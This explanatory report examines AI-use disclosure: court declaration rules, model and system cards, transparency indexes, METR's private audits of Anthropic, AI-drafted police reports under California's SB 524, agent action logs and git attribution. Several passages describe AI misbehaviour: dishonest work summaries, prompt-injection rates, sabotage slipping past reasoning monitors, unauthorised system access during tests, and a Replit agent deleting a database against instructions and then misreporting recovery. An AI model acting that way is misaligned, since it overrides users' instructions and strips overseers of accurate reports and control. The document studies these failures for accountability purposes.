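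More detail can also create a new reason to lie. With a yes/no flag, an author who used AI for spelling and one who let an agent run the experiments give the same answer, so the second is penalised no more than the first for being honest. A form with levels lets reviewers penalise the second author more, as some of the AI reviewers did, which makes it tempting to report a lower level. Detailed forms therefore probably get more truthful answers from people who are forgetful or confused, while people with something to hide may start understating their AI use instead of leaving it out. Comparing DAISY statements with independent logs of AI use, as Ahmetoglu and colleagues suggest, would show the size of each effect.

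### Changing the incentives

Canada's Federal Court has tried both threats and reassurance to get lawyers to declare AI use. Its June 2025 guidelines warned that failure to declare could lead to a costs order, according to Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*. Schmitz (2025), in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers*, reports that Chief Justice Crampton said that October that the court "won't hesitate" to raise the costs amounts or begin contempt proceedings, and that very few lawyers had declared AI use so far.

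If declaring AI use costs a lawyer $200 and the chance of being caught for not declaring it is 2%, any sanction above $10,000 would in theory be enough to make declaring worthwhile. But that is a large penalty for omitting a sentence from a document that may have no errors, and Canadian judges are supposed to use extreme caution before making lawyers pay costs personally. Raising the chance of detection would allow smaller sanctions, but detection software is a poor way to do it, because a method that estimates AI use well across thousands of papers can easily be wrong about one.

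In May 2024, the court promised that a declaration will not, in itself, lead a judge to draw an adverse inference. A year later, it had received four or five declarations. The promise covers only judges. The other side can still examine the document more closely, which is one purpose of the declaration, and clients can still ask for a lower bill. The Canadian Bar Association had warned in 2023 that disclosure might harm how the court treated a party's submissions and might put privileged information at risk, according to Law360's *Federal Court mandates AI usage disclosure*.

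Ontario asks lawyers about checking their citations rather than about using AI. Every factum, or written legal argument, must include a signed statement that the signatory is satisfied that each authority cited is authentic. Since all lawyers sign, the statement doesn't mark anyone as an AI user, and honest lawyers lose only the time spent checking. Anyone can test the statement by looking up the cases, so a false one is much easier to expose than undeclared AI use. It covers only authenticity, though, and a real case may not support the lawyer's argument.

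The engineer's verification statement in the retaining-wall case would work the same way. If a soil value didn't match the laboratory sheets, the builder's lawyers could show that the check had failed or never happened, without proving anything about AI.

Automatic records would make disclosure depend less on memory and goodwill. Some of the academics who helped design DAISY wanted software to log AI use as it happened and draft the disclosure from the log, while others worried that this would turn disclosure into monitoring. Lawyers would also have to keep privileged material out of the log. Software can log only the tools it is connected to, so it would miss a paragraph that someone copied from a chatbot on their phone.

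## What do model cards and system cards show users and auditors?

A model card depends on the honesty of the developer, who writes it in advance, rather than on the memory or honesty of the person using the AI system. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). According to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021), they recognised that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of its writer.

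Mitchell and colleagues wanted a model card to be a page or two long, and gave examples for two models, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic language. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists the nine sections they proposed. The first two describe the model and the uses its developer intended. The next five cover conditions that might change the results (such as the age of the person in the photograph), performance measures, test data, training data, and the results. The last two cover ethical issues, and warnings and advice. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people would use the cards to compare models before choosing one, and that the cards would help regulators work out what to ask about a model.

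Cards have since become far longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June, has 319 pages, according to the agency Digital Applied (2026). Cards have grown partly because a model like Claude does thousands of jobs rather than a smile detector's one, and partly because they also cover the safeguards around the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, released in September, describes one model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 is the same model with a different level of safeguards. A document about the model alone wouldn't show a buyer which tasks each product will refuse.

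### One card, part by part

The table covers parts of the June card, using Digital Applied's figures for the test results. Anthropic has since released newer versions. Prompt injection, in the fourth row, means hiding instructions in material that the system reads, so that it obeys the attacker instead of its user.

| Part of the card | What it reports | Decision it could inform |
|---|---|---|
| Forms of release | One model with two levels of safeguards | Whether a security team needs the less restricted form |
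| Biological risk | Results on tests of dangerous knowledge | Whether the developer should release the model, and with what safeguards |
| Honesty about code | 4.6% of the model's summaries of its coding work were dishonest, against 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6 | Whether to rely on the system's account of its work or read the code |
| Prompt injection | Attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, against 2.09% for Opus 4.8 | Whether to let the system open files from strangers |
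| Hidden sabotage | None went undetected when a monitor could read the model's reasoning, but 9.2% did if the model stopped narrating | Whether to rely on that kind of monitor |
| Coding ability | 29.3% on a hard benchmark, against 13.4% for Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for GPT-5.5 | Which system to buy |
| Effort setting | Best result on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at "high" effort | Which setting to pay for |
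| Changelog | Corrections made two days after release | Which version of the card to cite |

The row on honesty is probably the most relevant to the engineer in the retaining-wall case, because they may rely on the system's own summary of which borehole it used. A rate of 4.6% is about one dishonest summary in 22. But the tests were about code, and the rate for soil reports could be higher or lower.

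Some of the figures need more interpretation than they seem to. An attacker can try prompt injection more than once, and the testers made 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the success rate for a single attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0041)²⁰⁰ ≈ 56%

Successes probably cluster in a few weak scenarios, so the chance would be higher in those few and much lower in most others. The 0.41% figure can still reassure a firm that opens three files a week from known clients, but it shouldn't reassure one that lets the system read thousands of emails from strangers.

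A contract or audit file that cites "the system card" should say which version, because the card can change after publication. The first version gave "max effort" as the best setting on Vending-Bench, and Anthropic corrected this to "high effort" on 11 June. Anyone who had chosen the maximum setting because of the first version would probably have paid more for a worse result. Anthropic also corrected several charts that had the wrong model name. These are small mistakes in a very long document, and Anthropic listed them openly in the changelog, though the changelog is easy to overlook.

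### When the average misleads

Suppose the engineer is choosing between two AI systems that read soil values from documents. Each developer has tested its system on 1,000 values, 900 from typed tables and 100 from scanned, handwritten borehole logs. The engineer's job involves 40 values, 32 of them in scanned logs. The error rates in this example are invented.

| | Error rate, typed tables | Error rate, scanned logs | Average on the card | Average on the engineer's job |
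|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1% | 31% | 4% | 25% |
| System B | 4% | 14% | 5% | 12% |

Each average weights the error rates by the mix of documents:

average error = (share typed × error on typed) + (share scanned × error on scanned)

System A's average error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 31% = 4% on the developer's test and 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 31% = 25% on the engineer's job. Even if both cards were completely accurate, an engineer who compared the averages would choose System A and get about ten wrong values instead of about five.

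To address this, Mitchell and colleagues proposed reporting results for each group as well as overall. This works if the developer's groups match the user's task. A card that separates English documents from French ones wouldn't help a user whose documents are handwritten, and the developer of a general-purpose system can't anticipate every grouping that users will need.

The engineer could also run a small test on 40 old values with known answers, in the same mix as the real job. System A would make about ten mistakes, with less than a 2% chance of making four or fewer. If its error rate on the job really were 4%, there would be only about a 2% chance of five or more mistakes. In an afternoon, the engineer would learn more about this job from the test than from the average on either card.

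Even with the right error rate, the engineer couldn't tell which ten of the 40 values were wrong. The rate describes many runs, so the card would be the same whether a run had no mistakes or fifteen. Each run also depends on things the developer never sees, such as the files the engineer uploaded, the wording of the request and the other software the system could use. If a court asks whether the system opened the wrong borehole file on a particular Tuesday, answering requires a record of that run.

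### What developers leave out

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about their main models, including how they built and tested them and how people use them. The index counts information from any public source, so a company can make up for a sparse model card by disclosing the information elsewhere. The average score was 40.7, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37.

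| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers rewrote many of the questions and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But companies in both editions also lost points. Amazon lost two, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Harder questions may explain some of those losses, but not all, because some companies stopped publishing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

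The companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, how people use their models and the effects of that use. They published many test results, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat the test. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Without this information, scores are hard to compare, because a system trained on the test questions may have memorised the answers. If System A had trained on the typed tables in its own test, its 1% error rate would be weak evidence of how well it handles new tables.

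The three top-scoring companies all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues think the large, mid-scoring developers want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. Business customers may give them a reason, since they can make disclosure a condition of buying, as surveyors do when they question a supplier under the RICS standard.

An AI agent, which plans and carries out tasks with limited human involvement, combines a model with tools, permissions and instructions, often from a different company. The model's card may cover none of these additions. For *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) reviewed what developers had published about their agents, wrote to the developers, and found ample information on what the agents could do and where people could use them, but little on safety and risk management. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026)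 covers 30 widely used agents under six headings: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation, and safety. Autonomy and control would matter most to the engineer's insurer, because an agent that can send a report to a client without approval poses a different risk from one that can only draft it.

### Do cards change what people choose?

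Evidence on this is limited. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), which analyzed 32,000 model cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded models. Some people therefore seem to respond to documentation, or at least to its presence.

Downloads show which models people pick, but not whether those models are suitable. A well-written card could lead people to choose a model that is wrong for their task, as the cards for Systems A and B would for an engineer who read only the averages. In a fairer test, researchers would give some engineers both cards with averages only and others the same cards with results for typed and scanned documents, then count how many in each group chose System B. They could also count the wrong values in the finished reports, since an engineer who has read about a weakness may check that part of the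 work more carefully.

### The American rule for health software

Without evidence of this kind, American health regulators have had to decide whether cards are worth requiring. Health records software can qualify for incentives in federal programmes if a federal office, ASTP/ONC, certifies it. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that developers who supply predictive decision-support tools, including AI tools, with certified software must provide detailed "source attributes" for those tools. The regulator calls this its AI "model card" requirement. A hospital considering a tool that predicts sepsis, for example, could use the card to see what data the predictions are based on.

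The Biden administration introduced the requirement in 2023, and it took effect at the start of 2025, according to Healthcare Dive. It was meant to help health care providers understand what a tool could and couldn't do before adopting it, according to Digital Health Insights.

In December 2025 the regulator, ASTP/ONC, proposed ending the model card requirement. Its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven, and one of the revisions would "fully remove" the requirement. The proposal aims to reduce burden and costs for developers and health care providers. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the regulator cited model cards' lack of demonstrated clinical utility. According to ASTP/ONC's *HHS Proposes HTI-5 Rule to Streamline Certification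 Program*, the proposal also carries out a presidential order on deregulation and is meant to help keep the United States ahead in AI.

The main argument for keeping the requirements is that little else would remain without them. The law firm Nelson Mullins (2025) called them narrow, but also "some of the only existing federal transparency guardrails for healthcare AI".

The regulator's concern about clinical utility is a serious one, because producing a document that nobody uses is wasted work. But the requirement had been in force for less than a year, which gave hospitals little time to buy a tool, use it and find out whether the card had helped. Clinical utility is also a strange test for a document that most readers were supposed to consult before the tool reached any patient. For example, a hospital's purchasing committee might reject a poor tool because of its card, and doctors would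 not notice the benefit.

The proposal didn't end the duty, because ending it takes a final rule. If that happened, large hospitals could ask for the same information in their contracts, but a small clinic with one supplier would have much less leverage.

### What auditors see in private

A hospital's purchasing committee and the engineer's insurer can read only what developers publish. A few outside evaluators see far more but must keep some of it confidential. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information on compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their conclusions and whatever evidence they can share. In October 2026 it announced that it had begun giving "employee-like"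 access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's safety documents on more limited terms for about a year. In October, METR (2025) found the redactions in one report justified on balance and accurately marked. In early 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

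METR did not always agree with the company after getting private access. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR saw additional non-public material, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim.

In autumn 2026, two reviews of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, showed more clearly what public documents can leave out. Unlike a system card, which describes one release, the risk report makes an argument about the danger from several models, including unreleased ones. It makes eight claims about misalignment (AI systems acting on aims their developers didn't intend), including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors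 its own use of the models.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of that report. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. METR gave less credit to the safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

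The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the full public report could therefore have judged the overall risk correctly but still trusted the monitoring too much. That mistake would matter more with the next model, because if limited capability no longer kept the risk low, people's safety would depend partly on monitoring.

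Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed only minor wording and some points of method after Anthropic's comments. But if a company can veto reviews, readers can't be sure that the published ones are typical.

### Twice as fast, with most of the evidence missing

The second review involved much better access but much heavier redaction. From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and compute, and the company's forecasts, and it interviewed staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

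*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speed-up of 1.3 or three times wouldn't have surprised them. Readers can see part of the evidence, a combined benchmark score that had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, or between 1.1 and 2.9 times under other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks. They can't see the rest, which *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says includes the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help them judge whether the speed-up will continue.

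Anthropic's August report shows how a true public statement can mislead. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. "Less than two" and "about two" both describe 1.97 accurately, but a reader would probably take the first to mean something like 1.5.

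The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold meant to give early warning of dangerous acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the danger that METR was investigating, which is a serious reason to redact them even for people who don't care about Anthropic's profits. Withholding this information could also help Anthropic compete, and outsiders can't tell how much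 safety and competition each contributed to a particular redaction.

METR negotiated one useful protection, the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended heavily on what was missing. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A marked redaction at least shows that something is missing, unlike a lawyer's undeclared AI use, which leaves no trace in the document. Even so, according to Brinsa, METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

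### Can readers trust the auditor?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. In Gyges's view, METR has too few staff, has only the powers that Anthropic chooses to give it and can take away, and lacks the independence expected of an accountant. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but banks can't dismiss those supervisors.

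METR reported that Anthropic's monitoring looked weak and that the company might have crossed its own warning threshold. This is some evidence that METR wasn't only trying to please Anthropic, but it doesn't show what a stricter auditor would have found.

Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outsiders can judge the evaluators too. If evaluators released only a verdict, nobody could tell rigorous evaluators from friendly ones, and companies could hire the friendly ones. Published evidence also lets rival developers copy what works. Cotra finds that researchers at AI companies already read each other's system cards and risk reports for this purpose, but that these documents rarely have enough detail to be as helpful as they could be.

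Outside scrutiny can also help before the auditor has read anything. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of such tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The company found the fourth incident only because someone outside had asked for the records, and no average in a system card could have revealed it.

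### Six companies hire auditors

Arrangements like this are about to become more common. In September 2026, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

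Auditors can have very different amounts of access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, and said this met its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that claim plausible and praises the choice of assessors. But he argues that the agreements fall well short of the promise Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to embed evaluators with the same access as employees.

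The auditors may also have little to audit against at first, because minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring. The deeper problem, according to Cotra, is that most of the companies' current claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. An auditor can check whether a company searched the transcripts it said it had searched, but can't check a claim that "risk is low" until the company says what evidence would show otherwise.

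## What do edit logs and action logs add?

An auditor who wants to know how a mistake got into a piece of work needs a record of how that particular piece was produced. Police reports are a good test of such records because some American officers now let AI write the first draft, and prosecutors rely heavily on the reports when deciding whether to charge someone. Since January 2026, California has required police to keep some evidence of what the AI wrote.

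### From body-camera audio to police report

The best-known product is Draft One from Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026). Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) explains how it works. When an officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it. Five minutes later, the officer can open Draft One and choose one or more recordings. They enter the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether they made an arrest, then choose a length from about 200 to 800 words.

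Draft One analyses the transcript and suggests details to add, which the officer can type, speak or skip. It then generates a narrative, normally in the first person, with bracketed gaps where the audio lacked necessary information. The officer fills the gaps, edits the text, types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the narrative, and submits the narrative or copies it into another system.

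The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, investigated Draft One in 2025 and found that it uses a variant of ChatGPT and processes only the sound, not the video. If a man is holding a phone and nobody mentions it, the draft will omit the phone unless the officer adds it. The draft can also include irrelevant speech. In Heber City, Utah, Draft One produced a report in which an officer turned into a frog, because Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background.

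Police departments can switch on safeguards against careless reviewing. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a claim that a spy network consisted of trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. Another requires officers to change a minimum share of the words, set between 10% and 40%, but moving words counts as changing them. An officer could probably meet a 20% threshold on a 400-word draft by moving an 80-word paragraph to the end, without correcting anything.

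### Who wrote the mistake?

Plausible errors in an AI-drafted police report are harder to catch than absurd ones. Suppose a report says "the subject made a threatening gesture", an example the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) uses. The officer may have seen the gesture and added it, or the software may have inferred it from something the officer shouted. The signed report would be the same in both cases, and asking the officer may not settle the matter, since people who have worked with AI often misremember which sentences they wrote.

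When EFF investigated, Draft One kept no copy of what it had generated. An Axon product manager had said in a public discussion that "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", because the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon executive pointed out that officers using a word processor don't have to save every draft. EFF replied that a Draft One report, unlike a word-processed one, has two authors. That seems right, because a defence lawyer can question the officer about their own earlier wording but can't question the software.

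The lack of records also affected police managers. Policing Insight reports that chiefs whose officers used Draft One did not know which reports AI had drafted. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list of these reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months because each carried a disclosure containing the words "Draft One", which staff could search for. An AI-use flag can help an auditor find the reports worth examining, even though it gives a reader little information about any one report.

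Missing records can hurt the prosecution as well. ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026) describes an Arizona case in which a state trooper accused a man of driving drunk at 100 miles per hour. The trooper's report ended with a note that another AI product, Truleo, had assisted. Judge Daniel Fenzel said the court could not find probable cause because it could not tell whether AI had written the allegations "in whole or in part". He released the man, although the case may return to court. The department's lawyer said that troopers must check every AI draft against the camera footage, but the court had no record of whether this trooper had done so.

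Fenzel also gave limited weight to a Draft One report from the town of Gilbert because it gave so little detail about the AI's contribution, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026). The local prosecutors have since suggested a longer disclaimer, in which the officer states that they used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid" for things like grammar and organisation. An officer who used Draft One could hardly sign that truthfully, because the software writes the whole first draft of the narrative. The court would have learned more from a saved copy of that draft than from either disclaimer.

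### What California requires

California's SB 524, now section 13663 of the California Penal Code, imposes four main duties. The table compares them with what Draft One offered in May 2026.

| Duty | What the law requires | Draft One in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Name each AI program and state that the report "was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence" | Departments can add a header or footer, but officers can delete it |
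| Signature | The officer verifies that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct | The standard statement says the officer believes the report matches their recollection; departments can reword it |
| First draft | Keep it for as long as the official report | Departments can keep it, but the setting is off by default |
| Audit trail | Identify who used AI and any footage they used | Records the user and the recordings |

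The notice can go on each page or in the body of the text. Under the law, an AI draft is not an officer's statement unless it becomes the signed report. The law also restricts what vendors can do with police data.

Two law firms' summaries of the law disagree about the third and fourth duties. LCW's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* says that agencies must keep all drafts and a record of who made edits, while AW Attorneys' *SB 524* mentions only initial AI drafts. The enacted text supports AW Attorneys' summary. It requires agencies to keep "the first draft created", which it defines as the initial document or narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence", and it doesn't require the audit trail to name anyone who edited the draft. LCW's summary is probably based on an earlier version of the bill, because the California Legislature's *Senate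 Bill No. 524* (2025), as amended that March, required agencies to keep all drafts.

A department that followed LCW's summary would only keep more than it had to, but a defence lawyer who relied on it might expect an editing history that doesn't exist. The lawyer can compare the first draft with the signed report and see every change between them, but can't tell whether the officer or a supervisor made it, or when. The law therefore only partly provides what Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association called for. Senator Jesse Arreguín's *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI* quotes her as saying that everyone in the legal system deserves "to know who wrote the police report".

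### Did the features already exist?

In the California Legislature's official analysis of the bill, *SB 524* (2025), Arreguín, who wrote the bill, says that a footer, the program's name, an audit trail and saved footage are "already features built into products". That list leaves out the first draft, so it is compatible with what EFF found. The public defenders' association went further and said that Draft One could already do everything the bill required with only a change of settings, but Axon's own product manager had said the opposite about first drafts.

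The analysis also records that the Peace Officers Research Association of California, which represents police officers, objected to the cost of storing drafts and training staff. The legislature estimated that the total might exceed $150,000 across about 600 agencies, or roughly $250 each. Storage is a small part of that, because 100,000 drafts of 800 words would fit in about half a gigabyte. Finding drafts, redacting them and handing them to lawyers could cost much more, and this is the burden Axon's manager had in mind. But defendants can use the drafts only if someone does that work.

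The association also feared that the notice would make officers' work look unreliable even if they had used AI only for grammar. The saved draft partly addresses this concern because it lets an officer show how much they changed. The association's other fear, that the law would cover spell-checkers, doesn't fit the enacted definition, which applies to systems that write narratives from camera recordings or from an officer's dictated report.

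However, the narrow definition arguably doesn't cover an officer who types notes into an ordinary chatbot and pastes the result into a report. Handlogten (*Are your employees using AI tools you haven't approved?*, 2026) calls this kind of use the one "most agencies can't see" and found no rule on it from any authority above the individual agency. The FBI's security policy for criminal justice data, updated in June 2026, doesn't mention chatbots or generative AI.

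### Compliance in 2026

After the governor signed the bill, EFF said that police would have to save the drafts themselves or stop using Draft One unless Axon changed it. Axon changed it by adding a feature, scheduled for December 2025, that stores the original draft. The company says in its guide that the feature is meant to support new legislation. The public defenders' claim that compliance requires only a change of settings is therefore much closer to the truth now than when they made it.

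The setting is off by default, which Axon says gives departments time to update their policies. A California department that uses Draft One and leaves it off would therefore be breaking the law unless it saved the drafts some other way. Another setting deletes a draft when the department deletes the recordings behind it. If a department keeps footage for two years and reports for ten, that setting would delete the draft eight years too early, and Axon warns departments in this position not to use it. If staff redact a narrative while partially sealing a record in Axon's records system, the software also deletes the whole original draft, so they have to download a copy first.

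Police departments have responded to the law in different ways. Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* reports that Fresno's police, who adopted Draft One early, were already doing much of what the law requires. Every agency needs a policy, whether or not it uses AI, so the San Diego Police Department (2025) issued an order in December that banned AI-written reports. But *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* (McWhinney, 2026) reports that on 31 July 2026 the department asked companies for information about tools to help officers write reports, for a contract estimated at $500,000 to $3 million.

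A summary of new laws by the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department (LASD, 2026) lists the duties to have a policy, name the software and sign the report, but leaves out the duty to keep the first draft. The department may well cover that duty in its full guidance, but an officer who read only the summary would miss the one that most helps distinguish the software's words from the officer's own. It is unclear how many departments have switched the new setting on.

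### What a first draft can hide

A saved draft can also mislead people about who did the thinking. For example, a lawyer could draw inferences about the threatening gesture from the two versions.

| First AI draft | Signed report | What the lawyer can infer |
|---|---|---|
| No gesture | Threatening gesture | Someone added it after the AI had finished |
| Threatening gesture | Raised hand | Someone corrected the draft |
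| Threatening gesture | Threatening gesture | The software wrote the words, but the officer may have supplied the fact |

The last row is difficult because the officer may have typed "he threatened me with his fist" into the box for extra details, and Draft One works those details into the narrative. The audit trail shows that the officer added something there, but Axon does not store what they typed or said. The law describes the resulting draft as "produced solely by artificial intelligence", even though its most damaging sentence could have come from the officer.

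Draft One can even write a report from the officer's account alone, with no recording. The law requires the footage used, "if any", so when there is none, the draft is the only trace of what the officer told the software. Saving the officer's additions next to the draft would solve most of this problem with very little effort.

Comparing drafts also can't reveal something that both versions leave out. In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2026) argues that vendors have an interest in how reports describe their products. Axon sells Taser weapons as well as Draft One, so it might prefer that a report say little about a Taser that failed. This argument is about incentives and isn't evidence that Axon has influenced reports this way. To check whether it has, an auditor would need the recordings as well as the drafts, and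 enough reports to look for a pattern. This is a good reason for the audit trail to identify the footage.

### A log of one deleted file

Draft One produces text and leaves the officer to submit it. An AI agent can act on its own, so a useful log must also record its actions. Suppose the engineer in the retaining-wall case asks an agent to tidy the project folder, and the agent deletes the laboratory's results for borehole 3. The table shows an invented action log for this case.

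| Field | Entry | What nobody could tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 14:02, from the engineer: "Delete duplicate borehole files" | Whether the agent went beyond the request |
| Model and permissions | Model name and version; the firm's standing instructions; may delete files in this folder | Which system ran, and who allowed it to delete things |
| Inputs | A list of file names; no files opened | What the agent had to go on |
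| Tool call | 14:03: delete "BH3_lab.csv" | Which file it tried to delete |
| Approval | 14:03: engineer clicked "yes" to "Delete 1 duplicate?" | Whether a person agreed, and to what |
| Result | File deleted; backup available for 30 days | Whether the deletion worked, and whether anyone can undo it |
| Agent's message | "I removed one exact duplicate." | What the agent told the engineer |

The folder also contained "BH3.csv", a typed copy of the laboratory results with one wrong value. The agent treated the two files as duplicates because their names were similar. It never opened either one, so it had no basis for calling them exact duplicates.

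The log shows that the engineer's request was reasonable and that the agent carried it out badly. The engineer approved the deletion, but the approval screen didn't name the file. If the log had recorded only "approved by user", the engineer would have looked more at fault than they were. The screen's wording matters as much as the click, and whoever designed it may share the responsibility.

The result field has to come from the file system rather than the tool call, because a request to delete a file can fail. The log should also include the contents of any script the agent runs. Otherwise a hundred deletions could appear as a single entry such as "ran cleanup script".

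### The agent's own account

The agent's message is the easiest part of the log to read but the weakest evidence of what the agent did. The model writes it afterwards from whatever information it still has, and can leave things out or guess. The software around the model records each tool call as it happens, so that record doesn't depend on the model's summary.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He reported on X that the agent had deleted a live database after he told it to make no more changes. The agent admitted the deletion but told him that restoring the earlier version would not work. He tried it anyway, and it worked. A user who believed the agent's whole account would have given up on recoverable data. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", an explanation that no log could confirm.

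Newer models may report their work more accurately, but even at the 4.6% rate in Anthropic's June 2026 system card, a firm that runs an agent 100 times a week would get four or five dishonest summaries a week. The firm couldn't tell which ones they were from the summaries alone.

If the agent can write to the folder where the firm keeps the log, it can alter or delete the log, so the firm should store it somewhere the agent can't reach. People can alter logs too, and cryptographic signatures can make those changes detectable.

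### AI in the commit history

Programmers have kept edit logs for decades. Most use a program called Git, which saves each set of changes to the code as a "commit" with an author, a date, a message and the lines that changed. Anyone with access to the project can use Git to see who last changed a line. When AI writes the code, though, Git normally shows the name of the person who committed it.

Some projects and tools now add the missing information to the commit message. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, adds a line naming Claude as a co-author, though users can turn this off. Under the rules for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, contributors should name the AI tool and model version on a line that begins "Assisted-by". AI agents may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, where a person certifies their right to contribute the code. This is similar to California's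 combination of a notice and an officer's signature, and it keeps the record of AI's help separate from responsibility for the result.

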